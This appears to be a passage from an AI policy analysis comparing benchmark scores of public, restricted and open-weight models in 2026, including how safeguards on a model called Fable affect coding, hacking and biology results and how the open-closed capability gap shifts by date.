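Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to compare scores in one field with the general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Mythos Preview was similarly stronger in hacking than its general score suggests. The general gap on 20 April would have badly misled defenders deciding how urgently to prepare.

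### At the frontier in coding, behind it in hacking

By November, the same model could exist in two versions, since Fable 5.2 is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The table uses Anthropic's own results and lists a separate Mythos score only where the safeguards changed the score.

| Field and test | Fable 5.2, public | Mythos 5.2, restricted | Next-best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | | Claude Opus 5.5, 45.5% |
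| Coding, FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% |
| Scientific research, Terminal-Bench-Science | 74.6% | 75.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 68.1% |
| Hacking, CyScenarioBench | | 76.3% | Opus 5.5 without safeguards, 67.6% |
| Finding known flaws, CVE Rediscovery | | 89.6% | Opus 5.5 without safeguards, 81.3% |
| Protein design | | 85.1% | Opus 5.5 without safeguards, 82.6% |

In coding, the public had the best model in Anthropic's comparison, and vetted customers had nothing better. In scientific research, the safeguards lowered the score by less than one percentage point. Fable has no score in the bottom three rows. According to Help Net Security, when Fable blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers questions about hacking and Opus 5 answers those about biology. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, so a Fable user whose hacking question is blocked gets an answer from a model more than five months older.

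Even that may overstate what the user gets, because the older model has safeguards too, and the safeguards on Opus 5.5 blocked every attempt at CyScenarioBench. A member of the public using a closed model for this kind of work may get almost no help, while a vetted customer gets a model that succeeds about three-quarters of the time.

The public's best option for such work may be an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. In most fields, the best model available to the public is a closed one, but in a blocked field an older open model can be more useful. Barry estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. Mythos 5.2 came out after that, so the gap in hacking on 17 November was probably at least six months.

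OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, but Anthropic notes that the laboratories' results come from different tasks. The 15-point difference from Mythos 5.2 therefore does not show which restricted model was better.

### Other benchmarks and other dates

The choice of benchmark matters most for 20 June. On the ECI, the loss of Fable 5 barely lowered the best score available to the public, because GPT-5.5 Pro was within a point of Fable 5. An earlier edition of the index put GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead, by 161.29 to 161.00.

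The answer varies widely by test. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of 88% for Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), from the training-data company Mercor, reports that lead on a software engineering test. It also gives results for a second test, APEX-Agents, on which the public Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% and Fable 5 scored 45.0%, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, programmers and mathematicians probably lost a good deal, but people whose work resembled APEX-Agents could have switched to Gemini without loss.

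Fable 5's scores also depend on how testers handled blocked questions. Some evaluators accepted answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, while others counted a block as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis recorded Opus 4.8 answering about 8% of the tasks in its index. The share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If all of Opus 4.8's answers in the index were correct, counting them as failures would lower an average across all tasks by about 8 percentage points, enough to reverse many comparisons between leading models. Outsiders could not settle the matter by testing Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

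Open models also trailed in April on a second index, but by a smaller gap than on the ECI. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 54, compared with 57 for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading models already public on 20 April. GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 60, which widened the gap from 3 points to 6.

The ECI gap between open-weight and public models is just as sensitive to the date. The next table uses Epoch AI's September data throughout.

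| Date | Best open-weight model | Best public model | Gap in points | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| 23 April | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| 10 June | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| 20 June | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The gap more than halved between 10 June and 16 July, almost entirely because Moonshot released Kimi K3. Someone could therefore choose the June date to argue that open models were nearly a year behind, or the July date to argue that they were catching up.

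Recalculating the index has less effect on the gap. For 20 April, the gap is 6.1 points in the May edition, 6.5 in the next edition and 7.6 in the September edition. These gaps are equivalent to between 5.3 and 6.5 months.

The best public model also changes often. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. An average over many days would therefore describe a typical user's position in 2026 better than any single date. Epoch AI found that the gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points from January to May, close to the 20 April figure. Nobody can calculate a similar average for laboratory models until companies publish when each one became usable internally and how it scored.
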